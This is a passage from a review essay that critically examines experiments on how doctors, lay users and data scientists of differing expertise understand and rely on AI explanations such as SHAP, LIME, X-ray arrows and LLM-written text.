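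The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (p = 0.04), and 7.3 points higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease than those with more (p = 0.005). This suggests that knowledge of the particular subject matters at least as much as being a qualified doctor, which fits Kalyuga's narrow definition of expertise as fluency in one class of tasks.

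However, this measure of deference is seriously flawed when the task is hard, because it also counts people who just don't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time, and would then be classed as deferential. A lay user who ignored the AI and was right 69.7% of the time would get both wrong only 9% of the time, so on the easy task the measure mostly detects agreement with the AI. Students may have come out as more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

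The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse even without help. Deferential lay users got 65.8% of their unaided answers right, compared with 72.5% for other lay users. MIT's account takes this as a sign that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That could be true, but some of the difference follows from how the group is defined, because more skilled people are more likely to answer correctly at least once when the AI is wrong, which keeps them out of the deferential group.

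Columbia DBMI goes further and claims that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Two groups and a rough measure of skin knowledge aren't enough to establish that. The students also had medical training, so the experiment still doesn't directly compare doctors with the public on the same cases.

### Whether the AI should go first

Physicians may use explanations to check their own diagnosis, so it could matter whether they make one before seeing the AI's. The share of lay users who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's diagnosis first, although this was not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group given written reasons.

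The objection to the deference measure is weaker here because both orders used the same task and the same kind of physician. A low starting accuracy should therefore inflate both figures about equally. The main problem is the small sample. With about 19 physicians in each condition, a 19-point difference amounts to about four physicians.

Final accuracy was also about the same in both orders, for both lay users and physicians, so Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The case for the human-first order depends on whether it helps people catch serious mistakes, and testing this would require a larger experiment with more AI errors.

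### Arrows on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of different tasks by giving the same eight chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Physicians in the second group often read X-rays but have had little formal training in it.

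Each case came with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, chosen at random for each participant, arrows on the X-ray also pointed to the area that led to the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

A senior radiologist on the team, not an AI, wrote the findings, suggested the diagnoses and added the arrows. Six other radiologists tested the material beforehand. The arrows are therefore less like a heatmap, which may highlight something irrelevant, and more like an ideal explanation, with a very simple format and content from a domain expert. The experiment can show what such an explanation might achieve, but not whether any existing method can produce one.

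Gaube and colleagues excluded two cases, one with nothing abnormal to point at and one with a technical fault. In the remaining cases, arrows improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 points (p = 0.04) and radiologists' accuracy by 3.41 points, which was not significant (p = 0.12). These results are weak evidence that arrows help only the less expert group, because the researchers' main statistical model did not test whether the effect differed between the groups. A rough calculation from the two p values suggests that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time, even if arrows helped both groups equally.

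The radiologists also had little room to improve. Their accuracy was 88% without arrows when they thought the advice came from a human, and 95% with arrows when they thought it came from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help them substantially too. Gaube and colleagues also consider that radiologists may not need arrows because they can already work out where to look from the written findings. This would fit the expertise reversal effect, but the arrows did not appear to reduce the radiologists' accuracy, and the experiment did not measure whether they slowed the radiologists' reading.

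#### When agreeing is always correct

All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the participant agreed with the advice. A physician who always agreed without looking at the X-rays would therefore have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped non-radiologists read the images, or they may have just made the advice more convincing, and either effect would have raised the accuracy score.

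If Xu and colleagues had included only correct predictions in the skin experiment, written reasons would have looked like the best explanation for lay users, with a gain of 13.4 points and no loss. They found the 21.1-point loss only because they also included the AI's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge the limit of testing only correct advice. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect that the participants in this one would have failed too.

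Non-radiologists rated the advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came with arrows, while radiologists' ratings hardly changed. Arrows made little difference to either group's confidence. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when they thought the advice came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate. A self-reported measure alone would have given a poor idea of which group the arrows helped.

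### Differences other than expertise in the subject

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) question whether differences between users matter as much as designers assume. They asked 149 people to check internet comments that an AI had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each classification, and participants could correct the label or change a word's importance.

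Nimmo and colleagues recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits. They looked for links between these characteristics and engagement, trust, and both perceived and actual understanding. Very few of the characteristics showed any link, and only age and the trait openness were related to actual understanding. They conclude that researchers should rethink personalising explanations according to fine details about the user.

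This does not conflict with the medical experiments, because Nimmo and colleagues did not study expertise in the subject. They chose internet comments because judging them takes no specialist knowledge. Anyone fluent in English can recognise an insult, so in a sense all the participants were domain experts. The explanations could also be very easy to read. In the paper's example, one offensive word has a weight of 0.829 and the next most important word 0.030. Domain knowledge could make far more difference to someone reading a chart of seven blood values.

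The study has some bearing on machine-learning expertise because it found no link between experience with AI and understanding. But participants came from the general public and needed no knowledge of AI, so the sample may have included few machine-learning experts. Everyone also saw the same type of explanation, so the study can't show whether a version designed for a particular group would have worked better.

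Evidence from clinicians on whether knowledge of AI improves performance is mixed. In the X-ray experiment, physicians who reported more knowledge of AI were more accurate. But radiologists reported more knowledge of AI than the other physicians, which Gaube and colleagues think might explain the result. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, cites one in which knowledge of AI had no effect on performance and another in which it made performance worse.

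### What happens across many medical studies

In the same review, Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, two in which it helped experts more, and six in which it helped non-experts more.

These counts cover AI assistance with or without explanations, so a study could find that non-experts gained more even if participants saw only predictions. All the participants were health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge, and the non-experts were people like junior doctors and general physicians. The review therefore doesn't cover the public, the group in which Xu and colleagues found the largest losses.

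Counting studies this way also gives a small, inconclusive study as much weight as a large one. "Similar" often means only that researchers did not detect a difference, which is likely when samples are small. The median study in the review had 86 participants, or 43 in each group if half were experts. Even Gaube and colleagues, with over 200 physicians, could not reliably distinguish a gain of 5.66 points from one of 3.41. Some of the nine studies may therefore have missed real differences in either direction.

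The studies also defined experts differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training, so the same doctor might be an expert in one study and a non-expert in another. Non-experts tend to start with lower scores, so they have more to gain from the same advice. The six studies that favour non-experts could reflect these lower starting scores as much as any difference in how people use AI.

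Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. As with the lay users who judged moles, the correctness of the AI seems to matter. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, while in three they harmed performance more when the advice was wrong. But two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

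It is also unsettled whether clinicians should see an AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment. In the only study in the review that compared the two orders, clinicians did better when they saw the recommendation first. This goes against the advice of Xu and colleagues, but if the AI is usually right, clinicians could score higher on average even while deferring to it more.

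Only a few of the 45 studies looked at how expertise and explanations interact, and not all of them support giving experts simpler displays. In one, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's recommendation was uncertain. In another, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. If both results hold up, asking specialists which explanations they find useful is a poor way for a hospital to choose which ones to show them.

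## Experiments with explanations made easier to read

One way to make an explanation chart easier to read is to put plain text beside it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tried this with 128 people recruited online. Participants looked at seven charts based on published work, including a LIME chart of heart-attack risk, a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death, and a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. Another was a SHAP beeswarm plot, which covers a whole dataset and uses the position and colour of its dots to show several quantities at once.

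Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with text. Half saw the charts alone first, and half saw them with text first. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also process images, wrote the text from a picture of each chart and some facts about the model being explained, the data and the task. Each text covered, in order, what the AI is for, how to read the chart, what the chart shows in this case, an analogy, and what the chart means in practice. The text therefore contained information that wasn't in the chart.

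After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With text, average understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Understanding rose for every chart, with the largest gains for the circuit board (0.53) and the beeswarm plot (0.41), which people had found hardest to understand without help.

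The typical participant changed less than these averages suggest. The median gain in understanding was 0.14 points, or one extra point on one of the seven charts, and about a quarter of participants reported understanding less with the text than without it.

People who rarely used explainable-AI tools gained the most in understanding and trust. They also tended to give lower ratings overall, so their ratings had more room to rise. But 59% of the sample said they used such tools every week, which is a lot for an online panel, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. However, trust rose more among people who used AI often in daily life. It also rose more among people with a master's degree or higher, by 0.42 points compared with 0.16 among people without one.

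### Whether the extra trust was warranted

Nobody in this experiment made a decision or found out whether a prediction was correct, so the ratings can't show whether people were right to trust the model more. In a similar experiment with five right predictions and two wrong ones, text could raise trust by 0.50 points for the right ones and lower it by 0.34 for the wrong ones. The average gain would be 0.26 points, and the text would have helped people judge the model. The average would be the same if text raised trust by 0.26 points for all seven, but people would also trust the two wrong predictions more. The second pattern is a real possibility because lay users in the dermatology experiment tended to follow fluent text whether the AI was right or wrong.

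Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. They accept that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or may have given them an illusion of understanding by sounding logical.

The time people spent on each page gives some reason to suspect an illusion. The text for the circuit board is about 190 words long, which would take most adults around 45 seconds to read. Yet the median time on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. Many participants can't have read the whole text, although this chart had the largest gain in understanding. They may have picked out the one or two sentences they needed. But in an earlier run with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, the text nearly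 doubled the median time per page, and the overall gain in understanding was only slightly larger, at 0.43 points.

Some of the extra trust may also have come from favourable accuracy figures in the text rather than from the charts. The researchers had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements where it could, and participants read in the circuit-board text that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Even someone who can't read the heatmap could take that as a reason to trust the system. Excluding the two charts whose text included such figures reduced the gains to 0.31 points for understanding and 0.21 for trust.

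The evidence on trust also depends on people having seen both versions. In the first round, when half the participants had text and half did not, those with text rated their understanding 0.35 points higher, the same as in the full results. They rated their trust only about 0.1 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.40). This comparison is much less precise, so it doesn't rule out a real effect on trust. But people who see the same chart with and without text may guess which version should get the higher rating, and people using a tool at work normally see only one version.

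### Simpler content or simpler format

Truss and colleagues changed several things at once. Their text put the chart into words, taught people how to read it and supplied background. An explanation can be simpler in content, if its numbers come from a calculation that is easier to grasp, or simpler in format, if it presents the same numbers more readably. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*.

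For simpler content, they used a method called Occlusion-1. It resets one input to a baseline value, leaves all the others alone, and records how much the model's output changes:

contribution of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline)

SHAP averages this kind of change over many combinations of the other inputs. In the earlier heart-failure example, the predicted risk was 83% with both blood values, 70% without creatinine and 50% without NT-proBNP. Occlusion-1 therefore gives NT-proBNP 83 − 50 = 33 points and creatinine 83 − 70 = 13 points. These add up to 46 points, while the SHAP values add up to 38, because each Occlusion-1 value includes all the extra risk that arises when both blood values are present.

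The gap can be far larger in practice. Rago and colleagues used QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and invented patients with symptoms that suggested cancer of the stomach or gullet. One was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose estimated risk was 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points of this to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracted 2.2 for body mass index. These add up to over 108 points, more than three times the estimated risk. Each number correctly shows how the estimate would change if that one factor were different, but a reader who treated the numbers as shares of the risk would be badly misled.

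The researchers ran the same experiment on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Half of each group compared SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half compared SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 explanations written as a list of short sentences. Participants rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. The table shows the differences in rated understanding, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

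| Comparison | What differs | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart minus SHAP chart | Content | +0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | +0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) |
| Occlusion-1 text minus Occlusion-1 chart | Format | +1.06 (0.19 to 1.94) | −0.09 (−0.97 to 0.79) |
| Occlusion-1 text minus SHAP chart | Both | +0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | +0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) |

Rago and colleagues expected the simpler method, Occlusion-1, to be rated higher than SHAP, and were surprised by how unclear its advantage was. Its ratings were higher when they combined text and charts, but not when they compared only the charts. Their explanation, that people mainly preferred text, fits the public, who found the two kinds of chart equally easy and the text easier than either. It fits the students less well, because they rated Occlusion-1 about the same as text and as a chart. If anything, the students' ratings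 favour simpler content, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

Trust ratings were also mixed. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, by 0.46 points, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, by 0.57 points. Neither group's trust differed reliably between the text and the chart of the same numbers.

A full separation would also need SHAP explanations in text form. The researchers left these out because they couldn't see how to describe SHAP's averaging in sentences that were both faithful and manageable. The experiment by Truss and colleagues included text about SHAP charts, but it doesn't fill this gap because the text appeared with the chart and added other information.

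Changing the format can also introduce new confusion. The text version included the sentence "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". A patient could easily think the risk had gone up by about a third, from 24% to 32%. The sentence actually means that the risk would be about 1% if the patient could swallow normally.

#### What people had actually understood

Rago and colleagues also tested comprehension directly. 72% of the public and 86% of the students could find the most important factor in the explanation for at least three of their four patients. The researchers then asked participants which of four definitions described the percentages in the explanation. The correct definition for Occlusion-1 was the change in predicted risk when the factor goes back to its baseline value. Participants had read almost the same words beside the explanation on the previous page.

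The typical chance of choosing the right definition was between about 24% and 39%, depending on the group and the method, compared with 25% for guessing. These percentages are converted from the odds in the paper. Only the medical students with Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing, and the two methods did not differ significantly in either group. Yet average ratings of understanding were between 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10.

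The researchers suggest that the test may have been too hard. Even so, people who could find the longest bar mostly couldn't say what its length stood for, and their own ratings barely reflected this. For this test, the researchers pooled the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1, so it's unclear from the results whether the text version, which the public preferred, improved their actual understanding.

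### One tool for newcomers and specialists

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three general-purpose methods to DashAI, an open-source program for building models without writing code. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the model performs. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes as one input changes. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, explains a single prediction.

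Ten newcomers to machine learning and ten machine-learning experts tried these on a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Beforehand, everyone watched a video on how to set up each method and interpret the results. Everyone opened the explanation screen successfully. The success rates were 100% for permutation importance, 90% for the partial dependence plot, 80% for KernelSHAP and 90% for comparing all three.

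Abarca and colleagues give these rates only for both groups together, so the failures could have come from newcomers, experts or both. The test was also lenient, since participants had only to get the explanation on screen and interpret it aloud, with no stated requirement that the interpretation be correct. The task list assigned the separate methods to half the participants and the comparison to the other half, so the 80% for KernelSHAP may mean that two people out of ten failed.

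Newcomers mostly agreed or strongly agreed with favourable statements about the explanations, especially on usefulness, accuracy and trust. Experts' answers varied more, and they were more critical of whether the explanations were complete and had enough detail. This pattern fits a trade-off, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.082). Newcomers also reported more trust on a questionnaire, though its items were not very consistent with each other.

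Some of the ratings are hard to take at face value. Across both groups, the median response to the statement that the explanations "show me how accurate it is" was 5 out of 5, but none of the three methods shows how accurate a model is. Permutation importance comes closest, but it shows how much performance drops without an input, not how good the performance was to begin with. Participants had looked at the model's results in an earlier task and may have credited the explanations with what they learned there.

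#### Letting users ask

With DashAI, users have to know which of three charts they want. TalkToModel lets them ask a question in ordinary language instead. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It has a dialogue engine, an execution component and a conversational interface.

Suppose a nurse types, "Would this patient's risk still be high if her creatinine were normal?" (The question is invented, but it shows what each part has to do.) The steps are:

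1. The dialogue engine interprets the sentence. It has to identify the patient, the input to change and the new value, and recognise that the question calls for a new prediction instead of a list of important inputs.
2. The execution component carries out the request on the model and the data, and constructs the explanation. Here, it would run the model again with normal creatinine and compare the two risks.
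3. The dialogue engine turns the result into a reply, which appears in the conversation.

The risk in the reply comes from running the model, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had only a picture of a chart and some background to work from. But the dialogue engine can still misread the question. If it reset potassium instead of creatinine, the nurse would get a correct answer to a different question and might not notice.

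In the evaluation by Slack and colleagues, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease. Among machine-learning professionals, 85% agreed that it was easier to use. Because these figures concern different statements, they don't show which group the tool suited better. Truss and colleagues also say the system improved performance on objective tasks, which is stronger evidence than either percentage. But they point out that such a system relies on users knowing what to ask. A nurse who has never thought about what the model might be missing won't ask about it, but a chart may show it to her anyway.

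### Whether the text stays faithful

Text that replaces or accompanies a chart can misrepresent the model, either because the chart doesn't match the model or because the text doesn't match the chart. The second problem barely arose in the experiment by Rago and colleagues, because the sentences contained the same numbers as the Occlusion-1 chart. When a language model writes freely, the text may not match the chart. Truss and colleagues compared the text with expert-written explanations before using it, but a hospital or bank that generates text for every case could hardly do that each time.

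*Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence on this by measuring how closely a language model's output matched the explanations it was supposed to convey. In a single response, the model had to give experts a list of inputs with importance values and give everyone else a short paragraph. "Experts" here means people who develop and deploy models. Doctors count as non-experts, so a cardiologist would get the same paragraph as a patient.

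The data came from fitness trackers and questionnaires. A clustering algorithm sorted hourly records into two groups, which the researchers labelled as positive and negative well-being. They trained a classifier to reproduce the groups and used LIME to explain the classifier. They then gave a language model a person's values, the assigned group and a few worked examples of LIME's output, and asked it to explain a new record. The language model had to estimate what LIME would have produced for the new record, without running LIME or the classifier on it.

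On 20 random records, the best setup, the LLaMA3 model with several examples, ranked the inputs in nearly the same order as LIME, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation was 0.01 without examples and 0.91 with one example.

That jump is impressive but a little suspicious. If the same few inputs matter for most people, a language model could score well by copying the order from the example without considering the new person. The researchers don't report how well the example's ranking matched LIME's ranking for the other records, which they would need to show to rule this out.

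The correlation also applies only to the list for experts. Paraschou and colleagues made only a preliminary check of the paragraph, which is what most users would read. They looked at a few records and found that the paragraph mentioned inputs the list had marked as important. They leave checking for factual errors to future work.

The example paragraph they print shows why such a check matters. It attributes one person's negative well-being to low exertion and a low step count, and mentions 287 minutes in heart-rate zone 1. When the researchers describe the LIME chart for the same record, they highlight sedentary minutes, lightly active minutes and minutes below zone 1. The example paragraph mentions none of these, unless "zone 1" is a garbled version of "below zone 1". The paragraph also describes the person's activity at 4 o'clock on a Thursday, but 287 minutes is nearly five hours. The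 number could be a daily total, but a reader couldn't tell.

The paragraph also makes a subtler change by suggesting that inactivity may be contributing to the person's poor well-being. LIME can only show which inputs moved the classifier towards one group. The easier version turns a statement about the model into one about the person's life, and a reader might well act on it by exercising more. That would probably do no harm, but the same mistake could harm a patient in a cancer clinic.

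#### Ratings from one version and from two

In a study of 56 people, Paraschou and colleagues first showed each participant either a LIME chart or a paragraph. On a scale from −3 to 3 covering qualities such as clarity and efficiency, the chart scored 0.17 and the paragraph 0.46, a difference that was not significant. When all the participants then saw both together, the paragraph's score rose to 1.00 and the chart's fell to −0.16.

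The chart hadn't changed, so its lower score must have come from the comparison or from repeating the questionnaire. As with the trust ratings collected by Truss and colleagues, the benefit was much clearer when people could see both versions. The side-by-side scores can help a designer choose between the two, but they are a poor guide to how much a patient who has only seen the chart is struggling with it.

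### Reach, and the cost to experts

These experiments support the claim that simpler tools reach more users only if "reach" means making people feel they understand. Plain text strengthened that feeling among the public in every study that measured it, though sometimes only slightly. The only test of what people had actually understood from a chart or text found no advantage for the simpler method. None of the experiments studied people doing real work, so they provide no evidence about adoption.

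The samples also leave out many of the people simple explanations are meant for. Of the 56 participants who rated the fitness explanations, 39 came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were highly educated and used AI often.

No study here measured a loss for experts. The DashAI experts wanted more detail, but they had no fuller version to compare with and no task in which the missing detail could have caused a mistake. Paraschou and colleagues judged the list for experts by its similarity to LIME and never gave it to an expert. The text beside the seven charts removed nothing from them, so it could have harmed experienced readers only by taking up their time and attention. Its benefit was smaller for people who often used explainable-AI tools, but Truss and colleagues report that it was still positive, whereas a full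 expertise reversal would have made it negative.

Of these studies, the earlier research that Rago and colleagues set out to follow up comes closest to testing professionals making their own decisions. It found that a simple chart of QCancer's weights did not make general practitioners trust the algorithm more or follow it more often. This isn't evidence that a more detailed chart would have served them better. Higher ratings wouldn't have settled whether the chart helped either, since Amarasinghe and colleagues found that fraud analysts became more confident without performing better.

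The researchers could look for a loss fairly easily in a program like DashAI by planting a fault in the customer model, such as an input that the company records only after a customer has left. Half the machine-learning experts would get only the three simple charts, and the other half would also get the underlying data and code. The researchers would then compare how many in each group found the fault and how long they took.

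## Observations of data scientists using general-purpose tools

Data scientists are experts in machine learning, not in the subjects their models deal with. Watching them work shows whether skill with models changes how people use a general-purpose tool. Whether subject knowledge changes it, as when a doctor and a patient use the same tool, is a separate question.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The novices had some training in machine learning, so they were not lay users. Each participant got a notebook (a web page that combines code, text and charts) with a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. They explored it while thinking aloud, and could write their own code. The notebook included five displays:

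- a global bar plot, which ranks the inputs by their importance over all passengers
- a local bar plot, which shows each input's SHAP value for one passenger
- dependence plots, which have a dot for each passenger and show how an input's SHAP value changes with the input, and how a second input affects this
- a decision plot, which traces how the inputs move the model from its average output to its prediction for one passenger
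- a counterfactual table, which compares a passenger with similar ones to show what small changes would reverse the prediction

Participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions and gave an interview. The whole session took 68 minutes on average.

### Who counted as an expert

Volunteers took a 31-question test of AI literacy. The researchers classed those who scored 67% or more as experts and those who scored from 33% to 66% as novices. They then asked about each person's experience and usual way of working, and changed the label if the answers didn't fit the score.

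The paper describes it as rare for participants to be classified as novices or experts contrary to their scores, but its list of participants suggests that this happened to eight of the 23. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cut-off for experts, and one had tied with the best expert at 94%. The novices' average score, about 70%, was also above the cut-off. One expert had scored only 45%.

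The researchers had good reason not to rely on the test. In an earlier round of recruitment, 400 people got high scores, but most of those interviewed knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round. But using interviews to identify experts creates a different problem. One of the main findings is that experts give reasons for how they work, while novices recite textbook steps. If the researchers chose the experts partly by how they described their work, this finding is partly circular. The objection applies less to the findings about what people did with the SHAP charts.

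The experts in this sample also had limited experience, averaging just under two years on the job, compared with about 14 months for the novices. All the participants were between 21 and 30. Comparing novices with people who had built models for 15 years might give quite different results.

### Over-use by novices and under-use by experts

Experts started with the data and the purpose of the model. One wanted to know whether a passenger's cabin was related to their ticket class before deciding whether to use it. Others asked why the researchers hadn't checked the data more thoroughly or tried another algorithm. The experts looked at one SHAP chart of each kind, skimmed the rest, and used the charts mainly to check ideas they already had.

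Novices moved quickly from the data to the SHAP charts and based their account of the model on them. They asked what the colours and axes meant, went back to the same charts several times, and often trusted the charts over their own intuition. One said plotting everything by hand would have taken much longer.

Another novice remembered a chart as showing that men on the Titanic were more likely to survive than women, and then judged that a prediction for one passenger fitted this pattern. In fact, women were far more likely to survive. Counting the survivors of each sex would have exposed the mistake in seconds, but novices generally didn't check the charts against the data.

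Experts made a different mistake when a chart looked odd because the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers. Several blamed SHAP and took this as a reason to ignore it, and only two recognised that the chart might be correctly showing a fault in the model. Some also stopped looking at the charts once they felt they understood enough, and then relied on their first impressions.

Naqvi and colleagues describe these habits as over-utilisation and under-utilisation. The terms imply a right amount of use, which the study could not establish. For example, an expert who ignores SHAP and plots the ages directly may reach the same answer sooner.

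### Which charts each group preferred

Novices preferred the bar plots. They called the denser displays cluttered, hazy or confusing, and often misread them at first, though they became more accurate over an hour of practice. Their preference may therefore have come partly from unfamiliarity with the denser displays.

Experts preferred the dependence plots, the decision plot and the counterfactual table, and found the bar plots too simple. One liked the table because it let them compare passengers without writing code each time. The experts complained that the dense displays were needlessly complicated, but they wanted to draw their own conclusions rather than accept the obvious reading of a bar plot.

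These preferences support the view that simple tools give machine-learning experts too little, but only as evidence of what experts like. Everyone had all five displays, so the study didn't test whether an expert restricted to bar plots would have done worse. Preferences also didn't divide perfectly by expertise. The paper uses a participant's comment that the dense displays were "noisy" as an example of a novice's view, but lists that participant among the experts.

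### Why the higher quiz score proves little

Novices answered 80.9% of the ten questions correctly on average and experts 74.2%, a difference of about two-thirds of one question. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the groups were equally good. The data are compatible with anything from novices being about 20 points better to experts being 8 points better.

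Close study of the charts also helped participants answer the questions. For some questions, they had to tell one type of chart from another, interpret the colours or find the most important input. For others, they had to explain why the model had misclassified someone or how a change would affect a prediction. The paper reports only totals, so the novices' lead could come entirely from the easier chart-reading questions. Novices spent 12.1% of their session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts, a difference of about two minutes. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the charts.

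Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to these different styles of work than to ability. This is plausible, but it rests on what they saw and heard, because the two groups spent nearly the same time on the charts. Experts scored lower than novices but were about as confident in their answers (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.95 for novices), despite their doubts about SHAP.

### What a SHAP value of −0.86 means

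The experts mainly complained that they couldn't see how SHAP calculated its numbers. One was unsure whether a value of −0.86 on a chart was a slope, and said that knowing the calculation would make it easier to decide what to do.

It isn't a slope. In an invented example, a simple linear model lowers a passenger's survival score by 0.02 for each year of age, and the average passenger is 30. The slope is −0.02 for everyone. If age is independent of the other inputs, the SHAP value is the slope multiplied by the distance from the average:

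SHAP value for age = −0.02 × (age − 30)

A 73-year-old gets −0.86 and a 20-year-old gets +0.20. The Titanic model combined many decision trees and had no single slope for age, so the expert couldn't have found one in the chart.

The units are also hard to interpret. For this kind of model, SHAP values are normally in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. A contribution of −0.86 multiplies the odds of surviving by about 0.42. Depending on the other inputs, this could lower a passenger's chance of survival from 50% to about 30%, or from 90% to about 79%. Bars of the same length can therefore represent different changes in probability.

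The experts' complaint was therefore reasonable, even though the method is public and they had read a tutorial on it, because a general description of SHAP doesn't tell the reader which scale a chart uses or what baseline it starts from. Clinicians tend to ask for different things, such as normal ranges and trends. But the cardiologist who didn't know what a SHAP value was had a version of the same problem, though the experts' skill in machine learning let them ask a more precise question.

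Naqvi and colleagues suggest letting users view the details of the calculation on demand, including the settings, how much the values change under other settings, and a comparison with other methods. For novices, they suggest prompts to check a chart against the raw data. They did not build or test either version.

### Faults that data scientists missed

The 2026 study had no known faults for participants to find, so it couldn't measure what over-use costs. An earlier study did. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. (Harmanpreet Kaur is an author of both studies, so they are not wholly independent.)

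Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. A chart of those curves shows the model itself, whereas SHAP explains a more complex model after it has been trained. The researchers added to the data six problems that data scientists meet in ordinary work, and asked participants a question about each affected part.

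| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age of 38 had replaced the real age | 4 |
| Education appeared twice, as two separate inputs | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

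Nearly everyone spotted the first problem, which required only common sense about old data. The last four were faults in the data that the charts might have helped to reveal, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. The scoring was lenient, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. One participant saw the artificial spike at age 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided it made sense anyway. Participants' average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

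Most participants relied too heavily on the tools, which Kaur and colleagues call misuse, while two largely gave up on them (disuse). One of the two lost faith after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, much like the experts six years later.

#### Charts with the labels swapped

A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists tested whether they would notice an absurd explanation. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds of those surveyed rated the model ready for use.

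Only 5.6% of the data scientists could accurately say what the scores on the chart for a single prediction represented, and only 1.9% could for each of the other two types of chart. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort. Both tools are general-purpose, so the choice between them may matter even before anyone designs a domain-specific one. But the two groups also had different underlying models, because running SHAP on the GAM would have taken too much computation.

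#### What the 2026 study adds

Kaur and colleagues showed that data scientists both misuse and neglect general-purpose interpretability tools. Naqvi and colleagues found that novices tended to misuse them, while experts tended to neglect them, and that the two groups preferred different charts.

The two studies differ on whether novices or experts read the charts better. In the 2020 survey, people with more experience of machine learning answered more of the four factual questions correctly and were less willing to deploy the model. This result, from 197 participants, is better evidence than the novices' narrow lead on the Titanic quiz. Survey participants also saw results that others had already produced and had no notebook to explore, so experts had less opportunity to skip the charts and run their own code.

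The link between experience and caution was fairly weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues describe it as strong. Individuals often broke the pattern. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong in charts with swapped labels.

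### Faith in numbers

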